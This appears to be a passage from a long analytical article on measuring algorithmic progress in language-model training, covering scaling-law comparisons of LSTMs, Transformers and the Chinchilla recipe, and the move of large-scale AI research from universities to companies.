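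Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the bias could also run the other way if the companies with the best methods use the most text. In his simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year was measured as 16.5 percent or 93 percent, depending on which tendency he assumed. Part of the mismatch in β may also arise because Ho and colleagues mostly left out the irreducible error E, and a curve fitted to the whole loss has a smaller exponent than one fitted to the excess error. They report that including E did not change the halving time in practice. Even so, in an essay for Epoch AI, a researcher who worked on the 2024 study calls Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still believes that progress is severalfold a year.

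### LSTMs against Transformers

Whitfill proposes running experiments in which researchers control both the method and the budget. Gundlach and colleagues did this on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and no single refinement gave a twofold gain. Normalizing before each block instead of after it gave a gain of 1.87 times, rotary positions 1.44 and SwiGLU 1.17, while the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5 percent difference. As reported earlier, four refinements together gave only 1.33 times.

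The larger gain came from replacing the LSTM. At a loss of 5.3, a modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, a figure that already includes the later refinements. At a loss of 4.4, which takes a bigger budget to reach, it needed 29 times less. The team subtracted an irreducible error of 1.9 and fitted a curve to each network's excess error:

LSTM: 39.7·C^(−0.067)

Modern Transformer: 86.2·C^(−0.093)

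By these formulas, halving the excess error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. The gain from switching from an LSTM to a Transformer therefore grows as compute increases.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3×10^22 FLOP | Treated as scale-dependent |
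|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer, sized by OpenAI's 2020 recipe | 352 | Yes |
| Dividing the budget by the Chinchilla recipe instead | 3.7 | Yes |
| Later refinements and mixtures of experts | 2.6 | No |
| All together | 3,360 | |

Gains multiply, so the team compared their logarithms. Together, the two scale-dependent changes give a gain of about 1,300 times, which is 88 percent of the 3,360-times gain on a logarithmic scale. On this account, most of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions came from two old ones becoming more valuable as companies raised their budgets. Better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements might explain the remaining gap of about 6.5 times between 3,360 and 22,000.

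The result also means that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. For a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing compute, the compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2, the value the team took from earlier studies.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM run used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the curves extend five orders of magnitude beyond any LSTM training run. To test how much the result depends on the slopes, Gundlach and colleagues kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP and changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in each direction. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

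Other estimates suggest that the curves overestimate the Transformer's gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that put it at 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 FLOP, where their own formulas give more than 100. Ho and colleagues estimated a far smaller gain of 6.6 times at a budget of 10^22 FLOP, but they assumed that a Transformer lowers the excess error by a fixed percentage at every scale. That assumption rules out a difference in exponents, so their low figure is weak evidence against the steeper curve.

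The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings at each size might improve the LSTM's exponent. They used a single layer because it beat two layers at the smallest and largest sizes they tried, but that is weak evidence about LSTMs with billions of parameters. However, their training texts were only 128 tokens long, and Transformers tend to gain more from long texts than recurrent networks do, so the experiment may have understated the Transformer's lead.

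Some gains that the team treated as constant may also grow with scale. The later refinements moved the Transformer's exponent from 0.089 to 0.093. If that difference is real, the refinements' combined gain would roughly double by 2023 compute budgets. For mixtures of experts, Forethought cites two studies that found gains much larger than 2 times. One found a gain of about 7 times at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found about 20 times at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain rose with compute.

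The direction of the result is convincing because the gap between the two networks widened within the range the team measured. The size of the result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The 3.7-fold gain comes only from changing how a compute budget is divided between parameters and training text. OpenAI's 2020 recipe, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, puts most of any extra compute into a larger model, while DeepMind's Chinchilla recipe increases parameters and text in about equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues assumed DeepMind's fitted formula was correct and calculated how much compute the older recipe would waste. The table gives results from their equations for four compute budgets.

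| Training compute | Parameters and tokens, 2020 recipe | Parameters and tokens, Chinchilla formula | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP | 9 million, 1.8 billion | 29 million, 0.6 billion | 1.5 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 270 million, 6 billion | 230 million, 7 billion | 1.0 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 7.7 billion, 21 billion | 1.8 billion, 91 billion | 1.8 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 220 billion, 75 billion | 15 billion, 1,100 billion | 7.3 |

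At 10^19 FLOP, which four A100s can perform in a little over two hours, the two recipes are nearly the same and the gain disappears. A group that compared them only at that scale would have found no reason to prefer either. At 10^23 FLOP, the old recipe produces a model about 15 times too large, trained on a fifteenth of the text it needs.

Developers did not follow either recipe exactly, so the real saving was probably smaller. GPT-3 was trained on about three times as much text as the 2020 formula would have given it. By DeepMind's formula, a better division of compute between model size and training text would have cut GPT-3's compute by a factor of about 3, compared with 11 for a model that followed the 2020 recipe. Ho and colleagues likewise estimate a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of the period. DeepMind's formula also has limits. At 10^23 FLOP, it gives about 78 tokens per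 parameter, far more than the 20 that DeepMind advised.

### Better data or better models

All these figures concern methods, but Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better methods from that of better text. Patel and Han tried to separate them in the study discussed earlier. Their model recipes ran from GPT-2 in 2019 to the open model OLMo 2 in 2025. Their text collections ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a trained classifier. They trained every pairing of recipe and text at 3×10^18 FLOP and drew scaling curves at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much.

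When Patel and Han compared the oldest recipe on the oldest text with the newest on the newest, the gain was about 1.57 times a year, or roughly 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44. The effects of recipe and data on test scores were close to additive, as noted earlier, but that does not imply that their compute gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined methods, measuring a gain of 7.9 times where the separate gains implied 21.7.

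Data quality may matter less for the largest models, because junk text harms them less than it harms small models. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a company that trains for a very long time would have to repeat it dozens of times. Patel and Han say this works worse than training on a larger, dirtier collection. They add that the largest models are trained on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla recipe suggests, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run.

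Better recipes may matter more at scale, since many of their changes mainly keep large runs stable. The choice of test probably also favoured data. Patel and Han scored their models mainly on multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did worse on that test than the older OpenWebText. A programming test might have ranked them differently.

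### What a small laboratory gains and misses

If a method's value grows with compute, a small laboratory gains less from it than a large company does. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms gave only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to a decade of better hardware. Forethought makes the same comparison with an earlier version of their figures. Compute efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for companies that kept raising their budgets, but only 155-fold for someone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

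A small laboratory would not necessarily miss an idea whose benefit grows with scale. Training a Transformer and an LSTM on a few chips would have shown the Transformer winning by a wide margin, though it would have understated the idea's value. The Chinchilla recipe, by contrast, showed no benefit at 10^19 FLOP. Plain reinforcement learning on checkable answers was even harder to discover with little compute, because DeepSeek's smaller models hardly improved with it.

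Small tests also overstate the value of some methods. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company can discard these ideas after a larger test, but a laboratory that can't afford one may publish them.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

Companies also can't afford to test every idea at full size, so they train the baseline and the new method at several smaller compute budgets, each perhaps three to ten times the last. They tune both methods at every budget and fit a scaling law to each. If the new method's curve is at least as steep as the baseline's, they have a reason to try it at the next budget. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss this way before the run finished, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

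A ladder is only fair if every model on it has good settings, and the best learning rate changes with size. In 2022, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, published a rule for adjusting the learning rate, called maximal update parametrization, or μP. Each unit in a layer adds up weighted inputs, and the number of inputs grows with the layer's width. Adam changes every weight by about the learning rate, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. In a layer 16 times as wide, the same learning rate therefore moves the sum about 16 times as far, which can make training unstable.

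For the weights inside the network, μP divides the learning rate by the width, and it rescales the starting weights and the output layer to match. One update then has about the same effect at any width. If a learning rate of 0.001 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.001 × 256/4,096, or about 0.00006, at a width of 4,096. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed OpenAI's published GPT-3 of that size. The tuning used 7 percent as much compute as the final training run.

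The basic rule covers width but not many other things that change in a large run, including the number of layers, batch size, training length and weight decay. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW needs some of these adjusted as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues instead fitted a straight line, on logarithmic axes, to the best learning rates from their short trials. Such a line is reliable only near the sizes used to fit it, and the best learning rate for a short trial may be too high for a long run.

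Ladders have misled even well-funded teams, including Kaplan's, whose 2020 recipe came from one. Later studies attributed its errors to the small size of the models, a warmup that lasted the same number of steps in short and long runs, and parameter counts that left out the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. That table can hold a large share of a small model's parameters, about 13 million of 29 million in Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer. A ladder also can't reveal a failure that begins above its largest model size, such as the collapse of HybridNorm when Tencent moved from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters.

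### Whether ideas now matter more than scale

Some prominent researchers think that companies have got most of what they can from larger budgets and now need new ideas. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expects another age of research, "just with big computers".

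His main reason is that pretraining will run out of text. He says companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money, but he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the results. He also argues that new ideas never needed the largest clusters. By his account, no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he equates to about two current ones.

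Patel replied that the Transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with increasing amounts of compute. Sutskever agreed, and he also agrees that more compute helps a company build the best possible system. He has a stake in the answer because his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, less than OpenAI was then thought to spend on experiments in a single year. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but something important will still be missing.

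Sara Hooker, who formerly led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, is more sceptical of scale. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better, and in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* she argues that the link between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* lists two of her examples. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beats Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23, from her own laboratory, beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, with 4.5 percent as many.

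These examples show real progress, but parameter counts exaggerate it. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so Llama used about a fifth of Falcon's compute with less than a twentieth of the parameters. It used more compute than BLOOM, which was trained on fewer than 400 billion tokens. Small models can also be trained on text generated by larger models, so their own training compute leaves out part of the total. A new small model that beats an old large one shows that methods and data have improved, but a larger model built with the new methods might do better still.

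Growth in compute still contributes more than most individual ideas. If the training compute of the largest models grows fivefold a year, a method that halves the compute needed for training is worth about five months of growth, and most of the changes to optimizers and network design described above save less than half. Training models to reason is the main exception. Epoch AI's essay estimates that its early gain on difficult science and mathematics tests was equivalent to roughly 10 times more training compute, or about 17 months of growth, though the models need much more compute to answer each question.

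The essay also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which fits Sutskever's view. But reasoning is a poor example of an idea that replaces scale, since DeepSeek's method worked only on models that were already large. Sutskever's comparison with AlexNet and the Transformer applies better to inventing an idea than to measuring its value, which took far larger runs in both the LSTM and Chinchilla comparisons.

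## The move of large-scale research from universities to companies

In 2012 three people at a university trained AlexNet, then the best image-recognition network in the world, on two gaming GPUs. Training Grok 4 took about a billion times as many operations, and only companies do training runs of that size. Companies therefore do most of the tests of whether academic methods work at industrial scale, and they publish only some of the results.

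### Models, chips and people

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021.

Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which its staff choose for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for heavy citation. Allen and Taufer report that companies produced nearly 90 percent of the models on the list for 2024 and universities none. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports 95 notable models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of these, companies and universities jointly produced five, other organisations produced two and a university produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42 of the 95.

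The list slightly understates what universities contribute. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), which charts Epoch AI's data, counts a model as joint work only if at least 30 percent of its authors come from companies and at least 30 percent from universities, so a company model with a few university authors counts as the company's. Tsinghua University contributed to four of the 2025 models and the University of Illinois to three.

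Companies also buy most of the new chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they have the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice as much as Broadcom shipped the quarter before. By comparison, the whole cluster at Harvard's Kempner Institute has 1,144 GPUs.

Researchers have moved to companies too. In 2011, 40.9 percent of new AI PhDs went to companies and 41.6 percent to universities. By 2022 the shares were 70.7 and 20.0 percent, according to AI Index figures quoted in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026). Some researchers also return to universities. The AlexNet team of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton joined Google in 2013. If methods are counted by employer, those that researchers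 develop after joining a company count as the company's, even if the first experiments could have run on a university's machines.

### Four GPUs

The figure of about four GPUs for a typical academic comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a small survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Respondents were mostly doctoral students who heard about it by word of mouth, on Twitter or in academic chat groups. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the better equipped could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 percent had access to H100s, then the newest generation.

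Cloud rental did little to help, since 85 percent of respondents had no budget for it. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, a machine with eight A100s costs less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000. In 41 percent of cases, the institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, and one respondent sometimes waited two to three days for GPUs.

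People short of computing power may be more willing to answer such a survey, but other evidence is similar. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 62 percent of its participants, some of whom worked at companies, had access to fewer than eight GPUs. More than half had been unable to run some experiments because they lacked computing power. Fifteen participants, under 7 percent of the sample, had access to 86 percent of the GPUs reported.

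Academics can do more with four GPUs than they often assume. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to repeat the training of Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters that its developers trained on 64 GPUs for three days. Four A100s would need 41 days with default software, but 18 days with FlashAttention and a careful choice of memory-saving settings.

However, measuring how an advantage changes with scale requires models of more than one size. By the same measurements, four A100s would need 104 days to train one Pythia model at each of four sizes, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Comparing a new method with a baseline would take almost seven months, before any tuning. Adding a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take another 170 days per method. Shorter runs would cut these times, but one comparison would still take up a large part of a doctoral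 student's degree, while a company could finish it in days.

Governments provide some shared computing power. In the United States, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The money is for running the resource, but even if all of it went on H100s, at roughly $30,000 each according to Khandelwal and colleagues, it would buy about 1,170, close to the size of Harvard's cluster.

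Shared computing resources don't reach everyone equally either. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities accounted for 71 percent of the users of national computing resources and about three quarters of the computing time. ACCESS, the programme through which many smaller institutions get their share, is funded only until 2027.

### Who publishes, and with whom

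University researchers still write most papers on foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,517 such papers from 2022 to 2024, nearly all from eight leading conferences. The team used a language model to extract hardware details from each paper and surveyed 229 first authors to check them. They assigned each paper to its senior author's first listed institution.

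| Measure | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 1 | 87 |
| First jobs of new AI doctorates, 2022 | 20.0% | 70.7% |
| All AI papers, 2024 | 68.1% | 11.5% |
| Foundation-model papers, 2022–2024 | 4,851 | 1,425 |

The foundation-model papers mostly describe small experiments, and the median accepted paper used four GPUs. Only 13 percent of the papers dealt with pretraining, while almost half studied how to run finished models. Of the 140 papers whose GPU counts could be checked against the survey, 46 percent reported fewer GPUs than they had used, partly because authors left out experiments that never reached the final version.

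Papers that used more computing power tended to receive more citations, but Hao and colleagues caution that well-equipped laboratories also tend to be better known and better connected. At the one conference that publishes its rejections, accepted papers had used somewhat more computing power on average than rejected ones, though the amounts used by the two groups overlapped almost completely. Spending more on chips gives laboratories a modest advantage in publishing, much smaller than the advantage it gives them in building models.

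Companies are publishing less of their most influential work. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, Stanford HAI found that the number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, though the 2024 figure may change as citations accumulate. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, whereas in 2020 about as many models came with open code as with none.

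For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. They suggest that companies now hold back the work closest to their products. Another reason may be that the conferences accepted ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so the companies' share could fall even if they published as many papers as before.

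Several commentators have inferred that universities and companies are drifting apart, but the evidence for falling collaboration is poor. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, classified about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 by their authors' employers. They compared the share of papers with both university and company authors with the share that random teams would produce. If 80 percent of authors worked at universities and 20 percent at companies, a random team of five would include both kinds with probability

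1 − 0.8^5 − 0.2^5 = 0.67

If only 20 percent of real papers were mixed, the index would be 0.20/0.67, or about 0.3. The measured index mostly stayed between 0.23 and 0.37 for five years and showed no trend.

An index below 1 is weak evidence of a divide, because people in any field write mainly with colleagues in the same building. The trend is more informative, and it is flat. Between 28 and 37 percent of each year's papers had authors whose employers the program couldn't identify. After Maganur and Kejriwal divided these papers among the categories based on hand-checked samples, mixed papers made up about 27 percent of the total in 2021 and 28 percent in 2025.

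Two other studies found that collaboration between universities and companies grew over a longer period. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that joint papers at leading conferences have increased in number and share since about 2017. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) puts their share at about 25 percent across AI and finds it rising in most subfields. Universities and companies still write papers together, but universities have largely lost their part in training the largest models.

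### How the move can itself produce the pattern

Universities that can test only at small scale will tend to publish methods whose advantage shrinks with scale. Suppose two methods are equally useful to a company, each with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at 10,000 times a university group's budget. The baseline's scaling exponent is 0.10, the first method's is 0.09 and the second's is 0.11. By the formula for the gain, the first method has a gain of 5.6 in the university's experiment and the second has a gain of 0.87. The group publishes the first method and drops the second because it did worse than the baseline.

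If many groups choose in this way, the literature fills up with methods whose advantage fades at scale, even if methods that improve with scale are just as common among the ideas they try. A company that tries published methods will find that most of them disappoint. This does not mean that university researchers have worse ideas, because the same people with a larger cluster would have kept different ones. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

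Companies publish few of their large-scale tests of academic methods. When a company tries a method at full scale and fails, the inventors rarely learn why, so they can't repair it. Muon needed two repairs before it could train a large model, and a less persistent company might have stopped at the first problem. Outsiders also don't learn when a method succeeds inside a closed model. They can't tell whether academic methods work better or worse at scale than published results suggest, because they don't know whether hidden failures or hidden successes are more common.

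Missing experiments also lead people to credit the wrong cause. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learned to match images with their captions. Researchers at first attributed its success to its training objective. A more controlled comparison published in 2023 showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought, but by then many groups had built on the original explanation.

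Existing hardware and software favour the methods already in use. In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker called this the hardware lottery, because an idea can succeed by suiting the available chips and programs, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the networks ran too slowly on ordinary processors until people began training them on GPUs, chips designed for video games.

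The hardware lottery now favours Transformers with softmax attention. Engineers have written fast code for them and chip makers design for them, so a rival method may need fewer operations and still take longer to run. MiniMax went back to full attention partly for this reason, and equivariant force models became much faster once researchers wrote better software. A new method can therefore lose at industrial scale even if nothing is wrong with its scaling exponent. The hardware lottery explains some of these failures, but the method would still be a bad choice for a company that year.

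None of this can account for the gains that vanished when Google and Tencent re-tested changes to the Transformer on small models.

### Clark, Raffel and the purpose of academic research

In June 2026 Aidan Clark, who has worked on training large models at OpenAI, argued that the problems critical to general AI now require an amount of compute that only a few companies have. Good evidence supports part of this claim. The experiments behind newly adopted pretraining methods have grown, and DeepSeek's plain reinforcement learning hardly worked on its smaller models.

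Clark's claim is weaker as a statement about where ideas come from. Muon began on a single GPU, and the delta rule in Kimi K3's attention came from a Swiss university laboratory. Both needed a company to show that they worked in a model with a trillion parameters. Clark is right almost by definition if a critical problem is one whose solution needs testing at that size, but these methods are counterexamples if it is one that nobody can make progress on without a cluster that can train such a model.

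Colin Raffel, who once worked at Google, responded to remarks of this kind in August in *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* (Raffel, 2026). He writes for students who come to him in despair after someone at a company tells them their field is irrelevant. He concedes most of the factual claim. He finds it unsurprising that methods matter more at some scales than at others, and recalls a Google researcher telling an audience more than a decade ago that new deep-learning methods stopped mattering with enough data and compute. He also cites Google's 2021 re-test, in which he took part, as evidence that many methods fail in new software, though he notes that mixtures of experts and SwiGLU have lasted.

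His first argument is that most researchers and practitioners work at small scale, so a method that reliably helps there is useful even if it doesn't improve the largest models. The median of four GPUs in Hao and colleagues' sample supports his claim that most work is done at small scale. But many of those people now adapt or run models that a company trained, so a better way to pretrain a small model helps fewer of them than it would have in 2015. His argument is stronger for methods that reduce the computing resources needed to adapt and run trained models.

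Raffel also argues that limited budgets force researchers to be creative, and that some of the resulting methods do scale. He gives no examples in the post, but current large models use several such methods. His main objection is that calling academic work irrelevant because companies don't use it assumes that research matters only when it improves a product. Much of his laboratory's work has had aims contrary to those of companies. One programme developed ways for scattered communities to build powerful models together without a central company, and he now works on the risks of AI, work that he says often conflicts with companies' interests.

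Clark and Raffel can therefore both be right, because Clark's claim is about what it takes to advance the most capable systems, while Raffel denies that universities should judge themselves by that goal. They would disagree about whether a student who wants to improve the largest models should stay at a university, though even Raffel says that such a student might consider whether a company would be a more effective place.

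Chesterman and Loy, two professors at the National University of Singapore, concede more than Raffel does. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that universities can't compete with company laboratories at the frontier and should instead judge the quality of research, track where knowledge comes from, and act as a counterweight to private interests.

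University groups have already checked some claims about AI methods. Researchers at Stanford and the Swiss university EPFL carefully compared optimizers, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured how the Transformer's gain grows. But checking claims takes computing power too. The EPFL study would have kept four GPUs busy for ten months, even though its models were small. A university that gave up all large experiments would lose the ability to check claims about scale.

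### OLMo and Marin

Some organisations outside the large companies train fairly big models and publish the full details. Most open-weight models come with only the final parameters, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models with the training text, the code and copies saved during training. Outsiders can therefore change one part of a known recipe and measure the effect, as Patel and Han did when they paired OLMo 2's recipe with older text collections.

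Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits careful selection of the training text alone. This overstates the case because the model was also trained further in how to reason, and a few shared benchmarks can't show that two models are equally capable. The difference in compute is also smaller than the difference in parameter counts, as it was with the small Llama that beat Falcon.

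Marin, a project that Stanford researchers launched in 2025, publishes its research process as well as its results. Its members describe each experiment on GitHub before running it and leave the record there whether or not it works. Companies usually keep such records private, so Marin's records help address the shortage of published failures. When Marin trained a model with 32 billion parameters, the loss repeatedly jumped, although much the same design had worked at 8 billion. The team first tried to fix the run without changing the network, then added QK-Norm, which normalizes the queries and keys in attention, and the jumps stopped.

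Both projects trained their 32-billion-parameter models on roughly 6 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2×10^24 FLOP. That is about 350 times what a typical university group could perform in a month with four A100s, and about 1/430 of the training compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. Projects of this size can show that a method fails between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, as HybridNorm did at 3 billion in Tencent's re-test, but they cannot detect failures that appear only at trillions of parameters.

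They also depend on others for hardware. Marin trains on TPUs that Google provides, so its experiments are limited by how much Google gives. Public clusters are an alternative. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents expected Swiss universities to share 10,000 H100s. At peak speed, those chips would need about 19 months to match Grok 4's training run, and no other project could use them during that time.
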